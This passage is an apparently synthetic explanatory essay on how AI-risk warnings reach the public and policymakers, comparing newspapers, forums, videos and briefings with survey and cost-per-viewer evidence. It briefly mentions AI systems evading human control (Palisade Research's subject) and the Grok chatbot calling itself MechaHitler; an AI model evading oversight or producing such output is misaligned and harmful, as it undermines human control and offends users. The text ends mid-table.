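# Communicating AI risk: how newspapers, technical forums, direct briefings and rebuttals affect public and expert opinion

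## Channels, audiences and what counts as an effect

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes serious harm. The harm may be fairly ordinary, such as wrong medical advice or faulty code, or catastrophic. Existential risk, the most severe kind, is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of control over humanity's future. Most such worries centre on an AI system operating beyond anyone's control, where regaining control is very costly or impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on this and other risks with over 100 contributing experts, under a mandate from the nations that attended a 2023 summit at Bletchley in England. Some experts call loss of control implausible, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the report that experts differ greatly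 on how likely it is.

People who do find it plausible have worked increasingly hard to persuade others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area where a panel taught how to talk to ordinary people about AI catastrophe. One panellist, Jeffrey Ladish, left the AI company Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He had come to think that there was now plenty of such research and that the field lacked people to explain it to the public.

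### Audiences and channels

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development worldwide, described three target audiences in a 2024 strategy document. Its first priority was policymakers and their staff, because only they can pass and enforce laws. Some of them cannot check technical claims themselves, so MIRI also wanted to reach the advisers they consult. It wanted to reach the public because elected officials like to please their constituents. It wanted to reach technical people because they can find the holes in an argument and, once convinced, they persuade others and are hard to dissuade. MIRI did not expect to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts, and did not think it had to.

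The case for addressing the public rests on the claim that public priorities can change policy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that elites and institutions largely settle policy on issues the public ranks low, and that campaigns can change the outcome by pushing an issue up the ranking. They work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but most of the political science they cite predates the AI debate and concerns other subjects.

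A channel is the route by which a message reaches people. A news report is a journalist's account of an event or claim, and the person who made the claim does not control the wording. An op-ed is a newspaper opinion article by someone outside the paper's editorial staff, and the writer mostly controls the wording. Technical forums, such as the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong, are online discussion sites read mainly by specialists and committed amateurs. Videos range from clips of a few seconds to podcasts of several hours. A social media post is short and quick to write, and its reach depends on other people repeating it. A book takes hours to read, but the publicity around it reaches many people who never read it. A direct briefing is a meeting, call or memo for a particular policymaker or aide, usually in private.

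Campaigners seldom use only one channel. MIRI describes a cycle in which someone hears about AI risk on a talk show or social media, looks up a book or website, then subscribes to something that keeps reminding them of the subject. This makes it hard to credit any one channel with persuading someone. MIRI found the effectiveness of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews "hard to measure" and decided to keep using all of them.

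### From exposure to action

Exposure means that a message reached someone. It is the easiest outcome to count and the easiest to mistake for success. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to refine it for YouTube channels with this product:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is a weight for how influential the audience is, Qf for how well and how usefully the video conveys its message, and Qm for how closely that message matches what the assessor wants viewers to hear. The assessor sets all three by judgement. The share watched was generally assumed to be 33% when a creator had supplied no data, but one creator on the list replied that his most-viewed podcasts averaged 12%. No term in the product measures whether a viewer came to think anything new.

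Awareness means that a person knows of the idea. Far more Americans have heard about AI than connect it with extinction. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly 8 in 10 Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Otto, writing for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness, reports results from a stricter measure. The group asks American adults to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts as aware anyone who names AI unprompted ("robots" counts, "technology" does not). The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest round. With 300 respondents, chance can shift a figure like 24% by about five points either way, so the rise from 12% to 15% may be noise, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be. Otto calls the method rough and notes that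 some respondents did not take the questions seriously.

Belief is what a person thinks is true, such as that a catastrophe is likely or that it would be very bad. Answers about belief depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and other research in which the public rates catastrophe from AI as unlikely. These findings are compatible because people can worry about an event they think is unlikely.

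Policy support, meaning agreement with a measure, is already high. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's priorities, and AI does much worse on this measure. People can call AI urgent in a poll that asks only about AI, but to rank it highly they must put other issues lower. When Blue Rose Research (2026) asked over 8,500 Americans to weigh 39 issues in January 2026, AI came 29th, although it had gained more importance over the year than any other issue. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026)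 reported that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Politicians respond to the salience they perceive, which may lag behind actual salience. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a survey of senior congressional staff conducted in April, before the September 2026 warnings about AI, 6% placed AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, against 93% for inflation and living costs.

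Action means behaviour, such as contacting a legislator, voting on the issue, donating, changing jobs or, for a policymaker, sponsoring a bill. Trippenbach and colleagues used web searches as a weak indicator of action. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-known open letters and summits of 2023 and rose only in August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

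Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Someone may watch a video and forget it, understand the idea and reject it, or accept it and still dislike every proposed law. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, a study summarised in a forum post, found that news items and videos raised awareness of AI existential risk, but support for military involvement in AI development did not rise. That is an odd policy to test, and support for other policies may still have changed. People can also reach a later step without the earlier ones. Otto found that even some people who did not name AI as an extinction risk favoured a government-mandated pause. People may want regulation because of jobs or children without having any view about extinction, so high policy support is poor evidence that messages about extinction have worked.

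### Four kinds of evidence

A pre-post study questions the same people before and after a message, often with no comparison group, so it can show that answers changed but not, by itself, that the message changed them. *Changes in research competency of public health personnel*, a 2026 Thai training study with this design, lists the other explanations it could not rule out: outside events, people's natural development, the effect of taking a test twice, and regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme first answers to give more average ones later. In AI risk studies, outside events hardly matter when the second questionnaire comes ten minutes after the first, and regression to the mean matters mostly when researchers single out the people who were most sceptical at the start.

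Repeating the question is a bigger worry. *Evaluating the effectiveness of a digital education programme for Swedish municipal politicians* (2026) explains that a first questionnaire can itself set people thinking. It describes a remedy that uses four groups, so that researchers can observe the effects of the message and the first questionnaire separately and together. Some studies of AI messages lack even a pre-post design. In *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of respondents said that a three-minute message had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. They were judging their own change of mind just after hearing the case for it, which strongly encourages polite answers.

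A survey experiment randomly assigns people to see different messages, or none, and compares their answers. The average difference is the treatment effect. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the message, plus some random noise. Many survey experiments also ask the key question before showing the message. Unlike a pre-post study, this design has a randomised comparison group, and the extra question makes the estimate much more precise. To test for drawbacks, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments with and without the earlier question on 13,163 Americans. The question slightly weakened the measured effects, but they still recommend it in most cases. Earlier work that they cite found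 that detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers spread) takes about 1,000 people without the earlier question and 200 to 600 with it.

Randomisation does not remove demand effects, which arise when people give the answer they think the researcher wants. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) replicated five experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some participants the hypothesis in advance. On average, this did not change the results. Paying participants to confirm the hypothesis sometimes did. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately signalled the desired answer in 11 standard tasks and estimated bounds on the distortion that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a more recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand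 Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that demand effects probably have a limited impact and that good design normally deals with them.

A distortion of about a tenth of a standard deviation is a minor concern in survey experiments with large effects, but a bigger one when a persuasive message shifts opinion by little more than that. The estimate also may not hold for pre-post studies, where participants can more easily guess what is being tested. In a typical survey experiment, participants see one version of the material and have to guess what the others saw. In a pre-post study, they might answer a question about extinction, watch a video about extinction and then answer the same question again.

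The other weakness of survey experiments is that everyone in the treatment group gets the message, whereas real audiences select themselves. Leeper (2016), in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?*, traces the point to the psychologist Carl Hovland in 1959 and puts it in a form that is easy to write down. If a share α of people would choose the message, then

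average effect = α × (effect on choosers) + (1 − α) × (effect on non-choosers)

An ordinary experiment measures only the average effect across everyone assigned to read an article. If few people would choose a long article about AI catastrophe, that average mostly describes people who would never have read it. Leeper had 879 Americans read an article for or against a renewable energy rule, assigning it at random to some and letting the rest choose by headline. Randomisation hid differences between the people who would choose each article. People's choices also varied with the stakes. Among those told that the rule would affect them, 88% chose the article that matched their existing opinion, compared with 63% of those told that it probably would not.

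In their studies of partisan television news, Arceneaux and Johnson let participants change the channel and found that the viewers most open to persuasion were also the most likely to avoid the programme. This pattern may be weaker for AI, which divides Americans less by party than cable news does, but it suggests that forced-exposure experiments can overstate a message's effect when people are free to avoid it.

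A field experiment randomises something in ordinary life and records real behaviour, such as whether legislators open an email. Recipients can ignore the message, as they normally would, and usually do not know they are in a study, which largely removes both of the problems just described. But the outcome is limited, since an opened email does not show what the reader came to believe, let alone how they will vote two years later. Legislators are also few, so small effects are hard to detect.

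The fourth kind of evidence is an opinion trend around an event, such as polls taken before and after a prominent statement, book or scare. It captures the combined effect of the event and the reaction to it, at full scale, among people who encountered them in ordinary life. But it is hard to know what caused the change. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, examine the cleanest version, in which an unforeseen event happens partway through a survey, so that earlier and later answers can be compared. Even then, the event sets off replies and official statements that have their own effects. Something unrelated may happen in the same week, or opinion may already have been drifting. Someone may have timed the event to suit the public mood, as campaigners do. People who answer a survey late may also differ from those who answer early.

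*Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* reports over 45 million placebo tests, which look for effects where there should be none, on surveys from 40 countries. The usual methods for estimating the effect of an event that happens during a survey produced false positives at more than double the 5% rate that researchers nominally accept. Comparisons between separate polls taken months apart are even weaker evidence. Otto's series, for example, began a month after ChatGPT launched, and nobody can say how much of the rise came from deliberate communication and how much from people using the product.

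### The accounting formula

To compare channels, one can combine these quantities:

lasting changes of mind = people exposed × treatment effect × persistence

People exposed are those who took in the message. A newspaper's circulation is larger than the readership of any one article in it, and a view count includes repeat visits and visits that lasted only a few seconds.

The treatment effect has to be a difference in the share of people who hold a view, because a shift in points on a scale can't be converted into a number of people who changed their minds. It is also a net figure, equal to the share of people the message persuaded minus the share it repelled. It should be measured in people like those the channel reaches, but Leeper's equation shows that it often isn't.

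Persistence is the share of the initial effect that remains when researchers question people again later. The figure is meaningful only if the time between interviews is given, because half an effect remaining after a year is a very different result from half remaining after a week. It also depends on who returns for the second interview.

Because the terms are multiplied, a message with no effect produces a total of zero however large its audience, and a proportional error in one term produces the same proportional error in the total. The total applies only to the outcome used to measure the treatment effect. If that outcome was awareness, the formula estimates how many people became aware, which cannot support claims about votes.

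The formula also counts every person equally. Abramovitch and Chen try to avoid this with an audience weight, and suggest that an ordinary viewer might count as 1 and an audience consisting only of the American president as high as 1,000,000,000. A weight that large would outweigh everything else in the calculation, and no study provides one. The formula therefore suits newspapers and video much better than a private briefing for six people, where it is more useful to ask what those six did afterwards.

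## Who each channel reaches, and what their attention costs

The number of people exposed, the first term in that formula, varies widely between channels. About a third of the people in a 48-country survey use YouTube for news. The Effective Altruism Forum, one of the sites where people argue about AI risk, has had 4,500 logged-in users a month. But a small audience can matter more than a large one if it includes the people who will do the research or write the laws.

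### Newspapers and online video

In the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's online survey, 54% of respondents used social media and video networks for news, 52% used television and 51% used news organisations' own websites and apps (*Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report*, Reuters Institute, 2026). The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Social media and video came first for the first time, mainly because fewer people used the other two. Since 2020 television has lost 13 percentage points and news websites 12, while social media has stayed roughly level. Because the survey excludes people who are offline, it probably understates the use of print and television a little.

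The figure for news websites includes broadcasters as well as newspapers. The American Press Institute found that about half of American teenagers and adults never get news from a newspaper, in print or online. Most newspaper readers use a screen. Pew Research Center's *How U.S. adults access local daily newspapers*, a survey from December 2025, found that 30% of people who got news from a local daily relied mainly on the print edition, down from 54% in 2018. Pew counts a newspaper's social media posts as online access, so some of those it counts as online readers may see a headline in a feed and never open the article.

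Young people are especially hard to reach through newspapers. The Reuters Institute found that 52% of people aged 18 to 24 get news mainly from social media, video networks and AI chatbots, whereas television is still the main source for those aged 45 and over. Of the 18- to 24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never read one regularly, while the equivalent figure for television news was 21%. The institute sees little reason to expect them to pick up their parents' habits as they age. An op-ed is therefore a weak way to reach students choosing a career, and probably a better way to reach their parents.

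Established news organisations do better with people who care about the news. General interest has fallen, and a quarter of respondents now follow the news casually, typically about once a week. There are fewer enthusiasts, but they read and pay about as much as before. People also behave differently when news breaks. In Pew Research Center's *Americans turn to news organizations, search engines and social media*, 36% of American adults said they go first to their preferred news organisation for more information, 28% to a search engine and 19% to social media.

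Online video has the larger and younger audience. The Reuters Institute found that 77% of respondents watch news video online each week, and that all the growth is on platforms that news organisations do not own. For news, 34% use YouTube and 20% use TikTok. American figures are similar. Media Confidential (2025), a blog about the media business, reported Pew's estimates that 35% of adults regularly get news on YouTube, 20% on TikTok, 12% on X and 9% on Reddit.

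Individual creators make much of this video, and 46% of the institute's respondents get some news from them. Only 3% rely on news creators alone. People who follow creators use more traditional news than the average respondent, so adding a newspaper's audience to a YouTuber's counts many people twice.

These are audiences for news in general, and few of their members have watched a video about AI catastrophe. Most of the information about those who have comes from the creators' own statistics. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI risk, reported that a third of his TikTok audience was in the United States, 88% were over 25 and 61% were over 35. Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade, draws many viewers from Computerphile, a computing channel where he also appears. Marcus Abramovitch, who has tried to measure the value of such channels,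 described that audience as mostly young people interested in science and engineering. This is only an impression, and the creators have published almost nothing about their viewers' education or occupation.

### The technical forums

LessWrong is a public forum about reasoning and AI, where anyone can register and write. The same team runs the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site where only members can post directly. Moderators admit people largely on the strength of their earlier work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Members and moderators can also promote LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Each Alignment Forum post also appears on LessWrong, where any registered user can comment, so the membership rule hardly limits who reads it.

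Good readership figures are scarce. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a related community that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. The forum's team counted 4,500 monthly and 13,700 yearly logged-in users in the twelve months to September 2023. These counts exclude visitors who read without logging in, who are the majority on most forums.

LessWrong's users run an unofficial survey of themselves most years. The latest results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page are from the 2024 edition and were posted in March 2025. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (Screwtape, 2025) stayed open until January 2026. In 2024, 279 people answered, half as many as the year before. The organiser blamed a busy December and weaker promotion, so the drop is weak evidence about readership. Half of those who answered had taken an earlier edition, which suggests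 that the survey attracts committed users more than passing readers.

Their median age was 31, 92% were recorded as male at birth, and half lived in the United States. About 70% had at least a bachelor's degree, and 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. This audience is the forums' main attraction for anyone who wants to recruit or persuade AI researchers, and no newspaper or general video platform has one like it. Interest in AI varies even here, and the organiser admitted to ignoring most posts about it.

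### How people first meet the subject

There is little evidence about how people enter the AI safety field, but respondents to the LessWrong survey were asked how they found the site. The most common answer, at 22%, was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned about AI for over two decades. Another 17% followed a link from Scott Alexander's blog, 13% came through a friend, 10% from another blog and 5% from an effective altruism site. Among the 42 people who had joined within the past year, Alexander's blog and the fan fiction each still accounted for about a fifth, although Yudkowsky had finished the story almost ten years earlier.

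Newspapers are not among the published answers, but 17% of respondents fell under "other". How people found a website also doesn't show what started their careers, and someone who read a newspaper article and went straight into a government job would never have seen the survey.

The evidence for video is informal. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. They all named Miles first, and three said they work in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch had contacted four of the 50 because they worked in the field. He found the rest at a community space called Mox or a weekly social event, and he conceded that this skewed the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety. Trazzi objected that Miles had been almost the only person making such videos for eight years, so people were practically bound to name him. Trazzi added that quite a few people at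 AI safety organisations had told him they discovered the subject through his own podcast.

Nobody knows how many people watched the same videos and did nothing. Abramovitch also thinks a significant career change often takes one to three years of engagement with effective altruist material. If he is right, the channel that introduced someone to AI risk may differ from the one that got them to change jobs.

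### The price of a minute

Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, compared channels by dividing each one's quality-adjusted viewer-minutes, the product given in the last section, by its cost. The audience weight, Qa, is 1 for a random person from anywhere in the world. The fidelity weight, Qf, is 1 for the average Robert Miles video, so another video gets 0.25 if an assessor would trade four minutes of it for one minute of Miles. The message weight, Qm, has a maximum of 1 and falls to −1 for the opposite of what the assessor wants viewers to hear. Cost includes unpaid work at the creator's market rate, since few people work unpaid forever.

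Miles's channel is a good example because his average video is the reference point. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of the channel's videos and that it had cost $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million. That gives about 32 minutes per dollar. They set the audience weight at 12 and the other two weights at 1, and multiplying by these gives a score of about 380.

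They calculate that a dollar would pay someone to watch for 10 minutes at the average world income, or buy 8 minutes of viewing through YouTube advertising. An advertisement during the Super Bowl, America's most-watched sports event, would also buy about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 with an audience weight of 3. Before any weighting, a dollar spent on Miles's channel buys about three or four times as much viewing time as a dollar spent buying attention outright, and with the weighting it buys nearly forty times as much.

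Miles then replied that YouTube's statistics showed 46.4 million minutes for his channel, and he estimated that his videos for Computerphile added another 97.3 million. He also thought he had received only about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to include the income Miles had given up. The table shows the formula's results with these numbers and some different weights.

| Assumptions for Miles's videos | Minutes watched | Cost | Combined weight | Score per dollar |
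|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch and Chen's figures | 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 380 |
| Audience weight of 4, as for Rational Animations | 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 130 |
| No weights | 31.6 million | $1 million | 1 | 32 |
| Miles's figure for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 12 | 560 |
| Computerphile included, Miles's figure for funding | 143.7 million | $0.3 million | 12 | 5,700 |

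The last row understates the cost because it leaves out Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent. But the range is still remarkable for one of the best-known channels in the field.

The weights matter just as much for Trazzi's TikTok clips. Abramovitch and Chen first credited them with 18 minutes per dollar. Trazzi supplied a total of 4.15 million minutes, or 160 per dollar at Abramovitch's estimate of the cost. That falls to 16 with Abramovitch and Chen's combined weight of about 0.1, but stays at 160 with Trazzi's own weight of 1, which he had halved from 2 after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much.

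The ranking also depends on whether it measures minutes or views. Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the same channels by views per dollar. Trazzi's clips came first with 217 views per dollar, the next channel had 36, and Miles came seventh with 7. When Dickens combined views and minutes using a geometric mean, Trazzi fell to fifth and Miles to eighth. But Rational Animations, an animated channel that had spent about $4.4 million, came eighth on minutes per dollar with or without the weights, because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

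Dickens counted views because he thought a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch agreed that extra minutes are worth less, but thought the decline was slight. He would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour than 100 million watch two minutes. That makes an hour worth at least 17 to 20 two-minute views, whereas counting minutes would make it worth 30. His ratio seems plausible for someone deciding whether to change careers, but much less so for someone who only needs to learn that the problem exists.

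Subtracting revenue from costs distorts the score. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so Abramovitch divided by the remaining $250,000, which tripled its score. As a channel approaches breaking even, its score rises towards infinity, and once it makes a profit, the formula no longer makes sense. Abramovitch acknowledged that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. It would be more useful for a donor to know how many extra minutes a grant would produce, and he agreed that he had measured the average instead.

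Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, suggested advertising rates as a less personal way to weight an audience, since advertisers pay for influence over viewers. By his account, views of short clips earn 10 to 100 times less than views of long videos. That supports a low weight for TikTok, but advertisers care about who will buy things, so a congressional aide may be worth no more to them than anyone else on the same salary.

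The same calculation works for newspaper articles. Otto, whose awareness surveys appear in the previous section, estimated that the Existential Risk Observatory's media work had bought 254 minutes of attention per dollar before any adjustment for quality. He assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. He based his audience numbers mostly on circulation and thought they might be too high. If only a tenth of those people had opened the article, the figure would fall to 25 minutes per dollar. Estimates of what it costs to change a mind with an op-ed depend on experiments that the next section describes.

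Funders are already using such numbers. Mox advertised a paid fellowship for twenty AI safety video creators by claiming that each dollar spent on such videos buys about 120 viewer-minutes. When Chen published the estimates, he wrote that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might do more of them, possibly through a fellowship at Mox. He and Abramovitch were open about this and invited corrections. But they had compared only channels that were still going, and as a commenter pointed out, the cost-effectiveness of funding new creators also depends on those who fail.

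### Minutes or emails

Trazzi raised a more basic objection in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025), arguing that watch time is the wrong measure if the aim is to get people to act. He proposed replacing minutes with the number of views multiplied by the share of views that lead to a requested action. His example was a May 2025 video from Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel, made solely to get viewers to email their representatives about AI using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views.

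ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got 1.4 million views. From conversations with both organisations, Trazzi believed that this video had produced many fewer emails than the Siliconversations one. If so, it produced fewer than 0.15 emails per 100 views, a rate at least 17 times lower. He thought this was because Siliconversations relentlessly asked viewers to send emails, whereas other videos discuss AI risk in general and leave a link underneath.

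This comparison involves only two videos, the second number is hearsay, and one viewer can send several emails. But a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance alone, and the bigger video would certainly have ranked higher by minutes watched. Trazzi also has an interest in the comparison, since counting views tends to favour people who make short clips.

Abramovitch had already defended using minutes watched as the measure in the discussion of the original estimates. He agreed that funders are "trying to buy" thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government, and he used viewing time as a rough stand-in for engagement. He asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long, compared with a podcast or a book, and he planned to give reading more weight in future because it takes more effort. Another commenter replied that basically nobody acts on a half-hour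 video either. On this view, a short clip is useful because it prompts the platform to recommend more videos on the same subject.

Chen pointed out that a video can introduce people to the subject, persuade them to do something, or inform people already in the field. He expected short clips to be relatively good at introductions and worse at the other two. Trazzi accepted this, and conceded that counting emails might be short-sighted because a video could be the first step in a career change that takes years. In the end, he wanted to compare creators only with others whose videos serve the same purpose. That seems right to me, but it gives a funder no way to choose between the purposes.

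### The AI in Context videos

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs the YouTube channel AI in Context, has published the most detailed accounts for any AI risk videos. In a retrospective, 80,000 Hours (2025) described its first two long videos. One dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control within a few years. The other was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler.

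The first video cost about $160,000 including staff time, and the second about $174,000. The team had expected the first to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views, but by December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second had 2.7 million. People had watched them for 1.4 million and 419,000 hours respectively, a little over nine minutes per view in each case. 80,000 Hours put the cost of an hour of viewing at $0.11 for the first and $0.39 for the second, or roughly 525 and 150 minutes per dollar before any weights are applied. Abramovitch and Chen had used a cost of $126,000 for the first video, so even the cost of a finished video depends on how one values staff time.

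Neither result reliably predicts how the next video will perform. Much of the first video's success probably came from its subject, since the BBC's video about the same scenario was also unusually popular. 80,000 Hours promoted its video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, so some early viewers already knew the organisation. But the share of people who clicked on the video rose after that, which suggests that YouTube was showing it to new people who were more interested in it than the newsletter's readers. Hank Green, a well-known YouTuber, enthusiastically recommended the second video, but there was no obvious jump in views.

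80,000 Hours compared an hour of this viewing with an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach and probably pay less attention than readers do, but fewer of them would have found the organisation without the videos. It concluded that a video hour could reasonably be worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of a reading hour. At 1/3, the equivalent of one reading hour cost about $0.33 for the first video and $1.17 for the second. At 1/300, it cost about $33 and $117. 80,000 Hours thought that even the pessimistic figure compared well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

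The cost of a viewing hour is known to within a few cents, but its value is known only to within a factor of a hundred. 80,000 Hours had no good data on who was watching or whether they behaved differently afterwards. When a commenter asked what the videos were for, the team replied that it had not settled on a final measure and did not know how much impact it was having. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned, but was not sure how.

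## What a newspaper article or news clip does to its readers

The makers of those videos knew roughly what an hour of viewing cost, but not how it affected viewers. Researchers know more about the effects of newspaper articles, partly because they can easily give an article to some people and withhold it from others. The strongest studies are not about AI. Those that use AI articles are mostly smaller and weaker, and they are easier to judge after reading the general evidence.

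### Five op-eds

*The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) randomly assigned people to read one of five published op-eds or nothing, then asked everyone the same questions about all five subjects. In one, published in Newsweek, Randal O'Toole argued that users rather than taxpayers should pay for Amtrak, the American passenger railway. Michael Cannon and Christopher Preble argued in the New York Times for giving veterans vouchers for private health insurance, and Thaya Knight defended Wall Street in USA Today. In the Wall Street Journal, Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax, and Richard Lindzen complained that politicians were bullying scientists who challenge alarming claims about the climate.

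The ordinary readers were 3,571 people on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site that pays people for small online tasks. They received a dollar for each questionnaire. 84% of them answered again after 10 days and 69% after 30 days, without seeing the op-ed a second time.

All five op-eds moved readers towards the writer's position. On a seven-point scale, the shift ranged from 0.43 points for the climate piece to 0.92 for the defence of Wall Street. When Coppock and colleagues combined four or five questions on each subject into a single score, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations, according to the paper's *Errata*, which leaves its conclusions unchanged. That is four times the distortion from demand effects that de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth estimated, so politeness cannot explain most of it. Each op-ed had almost no effect on answers about the other four subjects.

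About half of the effect was gone after 10 days. Coppock and colleagues expected it to keep shrinking, but the results at 30 days were much the same. The researchers suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which wears off quickly, and also gives readers information, which stays with them. That fits the pattern, but the experiment did not separate these two effects, and they did not question participants after the first month. The remaining half would still be about twice the size of the distortion just mentioned.

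The second sample was people whose work involves politics or policy. Coppock and colleagues emailed 32,498 journalists, congressional staff, think-tank scholars, lobbyists, financiers and others. Just under 7% (2,181) took part, unpaid, and 1,358 of them answered again after 10 days. The researchers used four of the op-eds with this sample, dropping the climate piece to keep the groups large enough.

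The op-eds shifted the professionals' views by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, a little over half the effect on ordinary readers, but the effect varied widely by subject. The op-ed defending Wall Street shifted their views by 0.57 standard deviations. The one arguing for a flat tax shifted them by 0.10, which could easily be chance, although it had a clear effect on the main flat-tax question. The op-ed on veterans raised ordinary readers' distrust of the Department of Veterans Affairs by 0.77 points on the seven-point scale, but raised the professionals' distrust by less than 0.05.

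Skimming does not explain that last result. The original paper reported that the professionals spent 25 to 45 seconds less than ordinary readers on the op-eds, but *Errata* corrects the average difference to 17 seconds. On the veterans piece, the professionals spent 31 seconds longer. Perhaps they had already heard its arguments. If so, op-eds about AI risk will persuade policy professionals less as the subject becomes familiar to them.

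Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Cato scholars wrote four of the five op-eds, and all five took libertarian positions. Cato also paid the participants, and its staff published 944 op-eds in 2015, so it had good reason to hope that op-eds work. But it agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found, they registered most of their analyses in advance, and their data are public. The op-eds' politics may even make the result more useful, because the op-eds persuaded many readers who had no obvious sympathy with the writers. On Mechanical Turk, Democrats moved by an average of 0.58 points and Republicans by 0.88.

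### The cost of a changed mind

Coppock and colleagues went on to estimate what each changed mind costs:

cost per mind changed = cost of the op-ed ÷ (readers × change in the share who agree)

Their scores had no natural cutoff for agreeing with the writer, so they used the median score of the ordinary readers who had read no op-ed. By definition, half of that group counted as agreeing. About 70% of ordinary readers who had read the op-ed on the subject agreed, a rise of 20 percentage points. The rise among professionals was 12 points, and would be nearer 7 without the Wall Street piece.

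This is a loose sense of changing one's mind, because it includes people who start just below the line and shift slightly but excludes those who shift a long way without crossing it. Coppock and colleagues had not chosen the line in advance, so they also tried two others. With the line at the 25th percentile, the rises were 13 points for ordinary readers and 6 for professionals. With it at the 75th, they were 21 and 11.

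Informal enquiries by Coppock and colleagues suggested that a firm charges $5,000 to $25,000 to write an op-ed for a client and place it in a newspaper. An advertisement of the same size in the New York Times opinion section costs about $50,000. Estimating the number of readers involved more guesswork. The New York Times had a circulation of 2.13 million, in print and online, and its own survey found that 95% of readers looked at the opinion section. Coppock and colleagues assumed that a quarter of those people read any particular op-ed, which gave 507,000 readers. The same method gave 54,000 for Newsweek and an average of about 400,000 across the four publications.

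In the best case, a $5,000 op-ed reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20% of them, at about 6 cents per person persuaded. In a more cautious case, it costs $50,000, reaches 200,000 people and persuades 10%, at $2.50 each. Coppock and colleagues thought anything from 50 cents to $3 was reasonable.

Their formula has no term for how long the effect lasts. If half of the effect disappears within 10 days, the best case is 12.5 cents for each change that lasts a month. The cautious case may already allow for this, since the same decay would reduce 20% to 10%.

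The accounting formula from the first section includes persistence. Suppose a campaigner pays $10,000 to write and place an op-ed about catastrophic AI risk. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the lasting effect of an AI op-ed in this way.

| Assumptions about the AI op-ed | Readers | Share persuaded | Share of the effect that lasts a month | Lasting changes of mind | Cost of each |
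|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large newspaper, average effect in the op-ed experiment | 400,000 | 20% | 50% | 40,000 | $0.25 |
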